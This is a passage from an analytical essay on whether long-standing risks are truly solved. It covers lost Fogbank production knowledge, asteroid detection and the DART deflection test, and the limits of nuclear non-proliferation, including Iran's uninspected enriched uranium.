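Protection can also decay because the people who know how to provide it retire. The best-documented example comes from the American nuclear arsenal. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead. The work required a secret material called Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, hardly any records of the process existed, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The factory was gone too, except for a small pilot plant.

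The NNSA knew this and sensibly planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and look for a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, the pilot work stopped for a time because the money went to other warheads, and managers dropped the substitute, partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier project, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

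In March 2007, the agency found faults in its final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the GAO report showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The management was bad, but GAO also states that the NNSA had lost the knowledge. The agency needed time to relearn the process, and its managers used up much of that time.

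Better records might not have prevented the trouble. Staff reconstructed the process from old documents, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. But the original material apparently depended on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. Popular accounts such as Historic Mysteries give this explanation, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also points to an impurity, citing a 2009 article from Los Alamos. If the explanation is correct, the original workers probably couldn't have written down the crucial step, because they didn't know it mattered.

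Records are more useful when the people who keep them know which details matter or write everything down. Workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed factory that built thousands of plutonium cores for warheads, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still use those records.

The NNSA later said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. So people can recover lost skills, but here it took about eight years from the start of the programme to the first finished warhead. That delay was tolerable because the old warheads were still in service, whereas a country that had to rebuild its vaccine industry during a pandemic could not wait that long.

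### Forgetting how to build a bomb

Forgetting a dangerous skill can make the world safer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by working with others who already have it. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

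They base this on the history of nuclear weapons and on what designers remember. The physicists of the wartime bomb project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

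The argument has limits, because a country starting again would know that the bomb works, which nobody knew for certain before 1945, and would have published physics and far better computers. Fogbank suggests that tacit knowledge matters a great deal, since a rich country with some records and a pilot plant took years to make this one old material again. But the country succeeded, so forgetting delays a weapon without making it impossible.

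Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament. States would also have to break up the materials and institutions behind the weapons, change how people think about them, and set up new forms of governance. Inspectors need to know what a secret weapons programme looks like in order to find one, so if everyone forgot how to build a bomb, they might also forget how to recognise someone else's attempt.

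### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests for whether a quiet problem is solved.

1. Do people know what keeps the risk low? For smallpox they do, since the virus can't survive in nature without human hosts. Fogbank seems to have worked for years for a reason that its makers didn't know, and then stopped working when someone improved a step that looked harmless. A danger can likewise stay low for reasons nobody has identified, and a change that seems unrelated can bring it back.

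2. Does that mechanism work without continuing effort? If it depends on salaries, inspections, replacement parts or new people learning a skill, the answer is no. Past interruptions such as budget cuts, strikes and wars are the best evidence, because they show what happened when some of the work stopped.

3. Does anyone measure the residual risk? It is better to measure the protection itself than to count disasters. The people who do it should also be independent of those who want to claim success. PAHO relies on an outside panel of experts, described in PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*.

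4. Would people notice a failure in time? PAHO dates the American outbreak from 20 January 2025, so the United States kept its elimination status for 22 months after the outbreak began. That did little harm in itself, because doctors were reporting cases throughout. It would be disastrous for a danger that people could detect only through the official verdict.

5. Could people rebuild a lost capability in time? Restoring measles vaccination is comparatively easy because factories still make the vaccine. It would be much harder if they had closed and their workers had retired.

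The risk from a failure depends on the total time people take to notice it and rebuild. In the example of the 1% risk, suppose people take two years to notice that upkeep has stopped and three more to restore full protection. The chance of a disaster in those five years is about 1.5%. If noticing and rebuilding take fifteen years, the chance is about 8%.

The answers shouldn't be added up into a score. If people understand the mechanism and the solution needs no upkeep, the last three tests hardly matter unless conditions change. If it does need upkeep, all three matter, because measuring a risk doesn't help if the results arrive too late or nobody can act on them. The ozone layer does well on most of the tests, but it still depends on countries not restarting production of the banned gases. The year 2000 problem does better on the second test, since the date has passed and nobody has to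 keep repairing the same faults.

Critics can fairly object that almost everything needs some upkeep, so nothing would ever count as solved by this standard, and that the people who run old programmes will always say stopping them would be dangerous. But the tests only require society to compare the cost of upkeep with the harm that would follow without it, so some old skills can be allowed to lapse. Ending routine smallpox vaccination was sensible on that basis. Those who defend a programme should be able to explain how the protection would decay and roughly how fast. If they can't, their warning deserves less weight, though someone should still check before closing the programme for good.

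Conditions can change even where protection doesn't decay. The calculation about the atmosphere will stay correct because the laws of physics don't change, but a 1980 judgement that smallpox could return only from an existing stock of virus would be out of date today. When a danger depends on technology or people's choices, someone has to reassess it from time to time.

### Who has forgotten

Whether forgetting a problem is a good sign depends largely on who has forgotten it. One benefit of eradicating smallpox is that most people never think about it. They don't need to, because a small number of specialists guard the remaining virus and look after the vaccine. It would be a warning sign if those specialists forgot too, as somebody once forgot the vials near Washington.

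Measles is different because controlling it depends on millions of parents vaccinating their children. Few of them have seen a child with the disease, so the trouble of vaccination and rumours about its safety can easily seem more important than the danger. Vaccination may therefore become harder to maintain the longer measles stays away. If so, the decay rate rises over that time instead of staying at 10% a year, and a long period without cases is a reason to look at vaccination rates more closely.

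## Has the risk of asteroid impact been mostly dealt with?

Planetary defence is the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and stopping any that would. It has concentrated on two sizes of object. An object 1 km wide could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. One 140 metres wide could destroy a city but wouldn't cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have found at least about 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km, but only about half of those over 140 metres, so whether the risk has been mostly dealt with depends on the size.

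### The goals of 1998 and 2005

In 1998, Congress and NASA agreed on a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km within ten years. Astronomers reached it about three years late. In 2011, Amy Mainzer and her colleagues used measurements from an infrared space telescope to estimate that there were about 981 such asteroids, of which astronomers had already found 911, or 93%.

In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found about 24% by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The auditors conclude that the search never had enough money to meet the deadline. Telescopes found nearly 500 of these objects in 2014 and about 400 in 2024, so the search isn't speeding up. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical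 model, puts the total at about 20,000. Reaching 90% would therefore mean finding about 9,000 more, which would take more than twenty years at the present rate, although new telescopes should shorten that considerably.

### Counting asteroids that nobody has found

The simplest way to estimate how complete the asteroid catalogue is uses repeat sightings. If telescopes pick up 100 large asteroids in a year and the catalogue already lists 96 of them, it is probably about 96% complete. Alan Harris and Paul Chodas reached roughly that figure for objects over 1 km. The method assumes the missing asteroids are as easy to see as the known ones. But asteroids that have gone undetected for decades are probably on orbits that keep them hard to see, so the method may overstate how complete the catalogue is.

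In *NEOMOD 2*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023) simulated how asteroids drift out of the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, and where they end up near the Earth. They then calculated how likely a telescope of the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona was to detect an object of a given brightness on a given orbit, which depends on where the telescope pointed, how faint the object looked, and whether it moved fast enough to smear across the image. They measured the effects of faintness and speed by checking what share of the known asteroids in the images the software had detected. For example, if the telescope would detect a quarter of the objects of some type, and it detected 50, there are about 200. They adjusted the simulated population until the detections it predicted matched the roughly 14,000 objects that the telescope detected from 2013 to 2022.

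This gave an estimate of 936 asteroids over 1 km, give or take 29. The catalogue listed 854 in October 2022, or about 91% of the estimated total, give or take 4 percentage points. Nesvorný and colleagues accept that repeat sightings may give a better estimate for asteroids this large. Astronomers found seven more in 2022 and 2023, and at that rate it could take over a decade to reach 99%.

Size is another source of error. Most telescopes measure only how bright an asteroid looks, and a small pale one can look as bright as a large dark one. When astronomers revised their brightness figures, the number of known asteroids over 1 km fell from 898 in August 2020 to 805 in March 2023, although they had removed none from the catalogue. *NEOMOD 3* uses infrared data to allow for how much light asteroids reflect, and estimates that there are 830 asteroids of that size, give or take 60. A lower total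 doesn't by itself change the share that astronomers have found, because the correction should affect known and unknown asteroids alike.

### The risk that remains

Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that an object over 1 km hits the Earth about once every 650,000 years. That is a chance of 100/650,000 per century, or 1 in 6,500. No known object of that size is on course to hit this century, so the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered ones. If they are as likely to hit as the others, it is

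(100 / 650,000) × (1 − share found).

| Share of 1 km objects found | Chance of an impact per century |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,500 |
| 87% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 91% | 1 in 72,000 |
| 96% | 1 in 160,000 |

Assuming one impact every 600,000 or 700,000 years instead would change these figures by less than a tenth. The share of asteroids found matters much more, since raising it from 91% to 96% more than halves the remaining risk.

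The missing objects may not have a typical chance of hitting the Earth. Five of the seven recent finds have steeply tilted orbits, which makes a collision less likely because they spend little time in the plane of the Earth's orbit. But when Nesvorný and colleagues simulated 28 telescope-years of the Catalina survey, about 4% of large objects never appeared in any image. Many of those had orbits close to the Earth's in size, so they can stay out of view for years, and such objects may be more likely than average to hit.

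For objects over 140 metres, the same model gives one impact every 21,400 years, or 1 in 214 per century. With 45% of them found, the chance of an impact by an undiscovered one is about 1 in 400 per century. Harris and Chodas estimated one impact every 37,000 years, which would make that chance about 1 in 700. On either estimate, an impact by an undiscovered object of this size is more than a hundred times as likely as one by an undiscovered object over 1 km. The damage would be regional. The Inspector General's auditors say an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide that passed inside the Moon's orbit in 2020 would have levelled buildings more than 20 km away if it had hit. Most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated land, so a typical impact would kill far fewer people than one on a city.

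### Comets and the glare of the Sun

Long-period comets fall in from the outer solar system and may take thousands or millions of years to return. Astronomers can't catalogue them in advance, and usually find them only months or a few years before they reach the inner solar system. These comets also arrive faster than asteroids, and one moving at 50 km a second carries about six times the energy of an asteroid of equal mass moving at 20.

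In 2003, an expert team advising NASA judged that these comets make up only about 1% of the total impact threat. If that is right, the chance of a large one hitting is about 1 in 650,000 per century, and asteroid surveys will not reduce it. This risk was negligible when the asteroid risk was 1 in 6,500, but it is now between a tenth and a quarter as large as the remaining asteroid risk.

Ground-based telescopes also cannot easily detect objects approaching from the direction of the Sun. In 2013, an 18-metre object came from that direction undetected and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than 1,000 people.

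### What one more discovery is worth

Astronomers tend to find the largest asteroids first because they are the brightest. Larger asteroids are also more dangerous, so later discoveries remove less risk. If all 936 large asteroids were equally dangerous, checking the orbit of any one of them would remove a risk of about 1 in 6 million per century.

Each new discovery also takes more searching than the last. Suppose a survey started from nothing in 1998, found a constant fraction of the missing asteroids each year, and had found 91% of the total by 2022. It would then find about 63% of the missing asteroids every ten years. The first decade would have removed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The decade after 2022 would remove about 1 in 114,000, one-eleventh as much for the same amount of searching. Even that may be optimistic, because at this rate astronomers should have found about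 fifteen large asteroids in 2022 and 2023, but they found seven. Either the remaining ones are harder to find, or there are fewer of them, as the 96% estimate implies.

The large asteroids in the catalogue were never going to hit us this century, whether or not anyone looked. The estimated risk fell from 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 72,000 because people learned where the asteroids were going, which didn't change their paths. So far, the search for large asteroids has been more like the Los Alamos calculation, which showed that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, than like a vaccination campaign, which reduces the danger itself.

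In 1998, nobody knew whether one of these asteroids was on course to hit Earth. Finding one that was would have prevented a catastrophe if someone could then have deflected it. If deflection works half the time, finding 91% of the objects lowers the true risk by about 46%. Suppose an impact would kill 80 million people. Finding one more average object then prevents six or seven expected deaths this century if deflection works half the time, and none if it never works. For smaller objects, a warning has some value even without deflection, because people can leave the area.

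### The first deflection

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The pair posed no threat. NASA chose them because telescopes on Earth could time the smaller asteroid's orbit before and after the impact. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) reports that the spacecraft, which weighed about half a tonne and was travelling at 6.1 km a second, shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by 33 minutes, give or take one.

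That corresponds to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimetres a second. If an asteroid orbiting the Sun is pushed along its path, its distance from where it would otherwise have been is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. With the same push, a lone asteroid of this size would move about 2,600 km in ten years and one Earth radius in 25 years. An asteroid 1 km wide has about 290 times the mass, so moving it as far in 25 years would take roughly 290 such spacecraft. Larger spacecraft could reduce the number. With much less warning, a nuclear explosion is the only method likely to work on an asteroid that size, and nobody has tried it.

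Predicting the effect of a push is also hard. Debris flying off an asteroid adds recoil, so the asteroid gains more momentum than the spacecraft brings. Estimates of the momentum Dimorphos gained from DART range from about 2 to 5 times what the spacecraft brought, mainly because nobody knows how dense the asteroid is. Luinstra (2025), in *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination*, describes a study that tracked 104 boulders leaving Dimorphos at up to 52 metres a second. About 70% of them belonged to one cluster, which may have come from a large boulder that the spacecraft's solar panels struck. The boulders flew off sideways and probably tilted the asteroid's orbit, so a future mission might push its target in a slightly different direction than intended.

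The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage. Red Uno's *Estudiarán el asteroide cuya órbita fue desviada por la NASA* (2026) gives its planned arrival as 4 November 2026. The first results came three weeks later. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that one face of Dimorphos is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid itself, that the asteroid is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround the pair. Simulations that ESA described in 2024 had suggested that the impact had reshaped the whole body and that Hera would find no crater, but the regions far from the impact look much as they did before.

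The main result, that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and move it, still holds. But these surprises show that one test isn't enough to predict the outcome of the next. Hera still has to measure the asteroid's mass, which would narrow the estimate of the multiplier. The spacecraft will move to within about eight miles of the asteroids in December and release two small probes in January 2027, according to Popular Science's *NASA spacecraft created stadium-sized crater after slamming into asteroid* (2026).

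### Could someone misuse deflection?

In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Many more asteroids pass close to the Earth than hit it, so a deflection system could be misused far more often than it would be needed. They supported searching for asteroids but thought it safer not to build a deflection system until someone found an asteroid that required one.

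For large asteroids, progress in the search has strengthened this argument. A permanent deflection system that halved the remaining risk of 1 in 72,000 per century would have about a 1 in 144,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe each century. The system would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause an equally bad impact were higher than that, and nobody can confidently say it would be lower.

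But misuse would be difficult. An attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to pass very close, and would have to aim it far more precisely than a defender, who only has to make it miss. The attack would take years, during which astronomers everywhere could watch the asteroid and other countries could push it back. A government with the rockets and nuclear explosives for this already has quicker ways to kill people. Sagan and Ostro's warning is therefore a weak objection to tests like DART, and a stronger one to keeping nuclear explosives ready for large asteroids. GAO reported in 2014 that the United States was keeping some old warhead components while officials considered using them against asteroids.

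### NEO Surveyor and the 2024 YR4 alert

Most of the new money for planetary defence goes towards the 140-metre goal. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of by reflected sunlight, so it will see dark objects that other telescopes miss. It will also be able to look closer to the Sun. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres within five years, and hopes it will find 90% in 12 years.

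Unstable funding has delayed the project, and the delay has made the telescope more expensive. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in the 2023 budget year but gave it $90 million. The estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch date slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes both changes to funding constraints. Engineers were still working on the spacecraft's largest component, its sunshade, in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). The chance that an undiscovered object of at least 140 metres hits the Earth during a two-year delay is small, about 1 in 20,000.

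An alert in early 2025 tested the warning system. In December 2024, a telescope found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and calculations showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in January, which obliged NASA to notify the rest of the government and the United Nations. It peaked at about 3% in February, and within days further observations reduced it to almost zero.

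It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise and then collapse. Suppose an asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.2 million km long. The Earth is about 12,700 km across, so it covers about 1% of the line. If new observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it. The *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre lists 2,195 objects with some chance of hitting, out of 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids, and nearly all of these chances are tiny.

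The warning system worked for 2024 YR4, but it depends on finding the object in time. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide, on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. They found the asteroid that passed in 2020 only after it had gone by.

### Staff and money

In May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time workers. The Inspector General considered the situation largely unchanged from 2014, when a single manager ran the programme. Two internal reviews in 2023 identified the same problems, but neither led to changes, and NASA never released one of them because the reviewers expected senior officials to object.

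The equipment also needs attention. The telescopes and other assets that NASA uses for its surveys are over 21 years old on average, and one survey team expects many of its few staff to retire soon. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance to within a few metres, but the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, and the main antenna at Goldstone in California is out of service for maintenance until 2028. Arecibo had observed 802 near-Earth asteroids and the Goldstone antenna 488, by the count of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, and no other transmitter had observed more than 24.

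NASA spent $135.5 million on planetary defence in the 2023 budget year, and the yearly total has probably risen since. Designing and building NEO Surveyor costs about $1.36 billion over seven years, or roughly $190 million a year, and the programme that runs the other searches had $41 million in 2025, for a total of about $230 million a year. Europe's Hera mission cost €360 million, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*, which adds perhaps €45 million a year if spread over eight years. A reasonable guess for worldwide spending is therefore about $300 million a year, most of it for objects too small to cause a global catastrophe. NASA's share will drop after NEO Surveyor launches unless the agency starts another mission.

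The small staff isn't explained by a lack of public interest, since six in ten Americans in a Pew survey called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the work loses out within the agency because it has a practical purpose, while many planetary scientists prefer to fund exploration. This reason for neglect has nothing to do with whether the work would succeed. But a shortage of managers for the 140-metre search is weak evidence that more money would help much with the larger asteroids.

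### The five tests

The tests for whether a quiet problem is solved give different answers for the two sizes:

| Test | Over 1 km | Over 140 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know what keeps the risk low? | Yes, the known objects will miss | Only for the half they have found |
| Does it last without effort? | Largely, for this century | For objects with well-measured orbits |
| Does anyone measure the residual risk? | Yes, 4–9% are missing | Yes, just over half are missing |
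| Would people notice a danger in time? | Probably, except for comets | Often not |
| Could people build a defence in time? | Only with decades of warning, or untested methods | Probably, with about ten years of warning |

The risk from large asteroids has been mostly dealt with for this century, by measuring the danger rather than by learning to prevent an impact. Unlike measles, which returns when vaccination falls, the risk would stay near 1 in 72,000 per century for a long time if every survey ended. Near-Earth asteroids typically last for a few million years, so a new large one arrives only about once every few thousand years. Astronomers would still have to update the orbits occasionally. One known asteroid over 1 km wide, 1950 DA, has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of hitting the Earth in 2880.

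Astronomers have yet to find about half of the objects over 140 metres. If they stopped searching, the danger wouldn't grow, but they could lose track of some recent discoveries whose orbits they haven't measured well. Deflecting an object would take years. NASA needed more than four years to get DART from preliminary design to launch, the spacecraft then flew for ten months, and a small push needs years to take effect. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 eight years before it might have hit Earth, but they had less than a day of warning before 2019 OK flew past.

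## Has the spread of nuclear weapons been stopped, or only held back?

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference*, President Kennedy (1963) said he feared that there might be ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. Today there are nine. Six countries have built the bomb since he spoke (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

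Having nine nuclear-armed states rather than 25 doesn't by itself show that the problem is mostly solved. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* observes that people have judged the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons chiefly by whether new nuclear states appear. That is the same kind of evidence as a city's years without a flood. We also need to know why countries held back, and whether those reasons would last if people stopped working to maintain them.

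### Were the forecasts any good?

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he said the number of nuclear powers would grow "unless we are successful". We can't use his forecast to judge whether later treaties worked, because it described a world without them.

An earlier forecast is more useful because its deadline fell four years before the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes Kennedy predicting that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. By then only five had tested a weapon. Kennedy may have meant countries able to build a bomb, not countries that had one. If so, anyone who took this as a warning of 20 nuclear-armed states misread it, because many countries able to build a bomb have never done so. Part of the gap between the 25 nuclear states once forecast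 and the nine that exist today is probably due to forecasts that were too pessimistic rather than to prevention.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly throughout, with six new nuclear states in 63 years, or about one a decade. The latest, North Korea, first tested a weapon in 2006. If new nuclear states appeared at random, once every ten years on average, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in twenty years. So the lack of new nuclear states since 2006 is only mild evidence that the pace has fallen.

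### Countries that turned back

By most counts, about thirty governments have at some time explored building a bomb, and ten have done it. These are the best-known cases of countries that gave up weapons or programmes:

| Country | What it had | When it stopped | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | 1989–1991 | The end of the Cold War and of apartheid |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Thousands of Soviet warheads | 1992–1996 | Pressure, money, and Moscow's control of the launch codes |
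| Sweden | Advanced weapons research | 1960s | Cost and opposition at home |
| South Korea | A secret programme | 1970s | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | A secret programme | 1970s, and again in 1988 | American pressure |
| Argentina, Brazil | Rival programmes with possible military aims | About 1990 | Civilian governments and the end of the rivalry |
| Iraq | A large secret programme | 1991 | Military defeat, then inspections |
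| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design bought abroad | 2003 | Sanctions, diplomacy and an intercepted shipment |

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Ukraine handed over its warheads in return for promises, including one from Russia to respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Any government considering a similar deal now will remember those invasions.

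### Why most countries don't have the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear states, which promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

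That is a good record, although Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors in the 1980s visited the sites Iraq declared and missed the rest. Still, both countries had to hide their work, which made it slower and more expensive.

American pressure explains some cases better than the treaty does. South Korea began its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some American troops from the country. American officials then persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plutonium extraction plant, and warned South Korea that it was risking the alliance. But pressure on Pakistan failed. Its leaders thought they needed the bomb to survive next to India, and in the 1980s the United States needed their help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

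Controls on materials work by delaying a weapons programme. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make, so a country that can't buy them or the equipment to make them may need decades. India's first test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporting countries tightened their rules afterwards. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later evaded such rules by selling centrifuges to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Export controls aren't the reason Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons, since both have the technology.

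Many countries never wanted the bomb. Mexico or Indonesia would have to spend a great deal on one, and neither has an enemy it would deter. Sweden had a capable programme and dropped it even though it had no alliance to fall back on. But a country's interest in the bomb depends partly on the other factors that have limited its spread. Japan would probably want one much more if it doubted that America would defend it, or if South Korea had one.

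No single reason explains why most countries don't have nuclear weapons. Most were probably not interested, so nobody had to stop them. The twenty or so governments that explored building a bomb and then stopped are the ones that treaties, alliances and export controls could have influenced.

### What the statistics can show

Researchers have tried to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, but countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in the bomb and join, while ten want it and stay out. Members will then pursue weapons far less often than non-members, even if the treaty has no effect.

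*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* sorts scholars' explanations into five groups. They include national security, international pressure and global norms, all of which could keep a country from building weapons even without a treaty.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they first used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then matched similar countries that differed in membership and compared how often members and non-members pursued weapons. The estimated chance of a country pursuing weapons in any year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

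That difference of 5.5 percentage points can't apply to all of the treaty's roughly 185 non-nuclear members, because some, such as the Vatican and Tuvalu, would not build nuclear weapons even without the treaty. If it did apply to all of them, the treaty would be keeping about ten countries from pursuing the bomb at any time.

Matching works only on what researchers can observe, and governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the treaty has no effect, and that governments that secretly want the bomb pursue it in 10% of years and all others in 1%. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result would then require about 63% of the matched non-members to want it secretly, compared with less than 2% of members. That is a big difference between groups that look alike in the data, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that hidden differences would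 have to be large to reverse their finding. But a difference that big isn't absurd, because few countries stayed outside the treaty for long, and those that did, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, often had a reason to stay out.

The data are also thin, because nobody knows exactly when some secret programmes began or ended, and so few countries have built weapons that recoding one or two cases can change a result. Of 13 earlier studies that CSIS counts, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The treaty probably reduced the spread, but nobody can say by how much. The statistics also cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of American pressure, which is one reason countries such as South Korea joined.

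### The work that few people remember

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons were in four new countries, and many of the people guarding its nuclear material were not being paid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on the problem. Private foundations had paid for some of the research behind the idea. The Nunn-Lugar programme helped move warheads back to Russia, cut up missiles and bombers, and put locks and detectors on nuclear stores. It had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads by the time Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013.

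In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, enough for about 24 bombs at the IAEA's standard figure of 25 kg each. At Kazakhstan's old Soviet test site, scavengers looking for copper were digging near tunnels that still held plutonium. American, Russian and Kazakh scientists spent 17 years and $150 million sealing in the plutonium, and finished in 2012. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its warheads, and American power stations used it as fuel.

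Part of the Soviet problem is permanently gone, because diluted uranium stays diluted unless somebody enriches it again. Another part depends on Russia repairing the fences around its stores and keeping them guarded, which foreigners can no longer check. The Nunn-Lugar programme still exists, with about $350 million a year in the mid-2020s, but more than half of that now goes to biological dangers.

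The IAEA does most of the routine checking elsewhere. Its regular budget is roughly €430 million a year, of which around €170 million pays for verification. Its inspectors weigh nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and take swabs that can reveal secret enrichment. After the failure in Iraq, the agency drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government hasn't declared. About 140 countries have accepted it.

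### Iran without inspectors

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel and the United States then bombed the main sites, and Iran stopped inspections there. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

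The International Atomic Energy Agency has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. At 25 kg per weapon, this is enough for ten or eleven weapons, which fits the agency's estimate of up to ten if Iran enriched the uranium further.

Uranium enriched to 60% has already been through most of the enrichment needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are the heavier kind that enrichment removes. If no uranium-235 is lost on the way, reaching 60% means removing all but about five of the 993, and reaching 90% means removing only four more.

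On 15 November 2026, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out giving the IAEA access to the damaged sites until the war has definitively ended and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suggested that the agency wanted access to learn how well American weapons had worked. Iran says it is still meeting its obligations. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But satellites can't show what is inside a canister, and the agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material.

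*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that an agreement's viability may depend on: whether inspectors can detect a serious violation, how soon they detect it, and how others respond. In Iran, the response has made violations harder to detect. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, so other governments may conclude that openness to inspectors helps their enemies choose targets. They may also notice that nobody has bombed North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Others could draw the opposite lesson, that the most dangerous position is to be close to a bomb without having one.

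### Allies who are thinking about it

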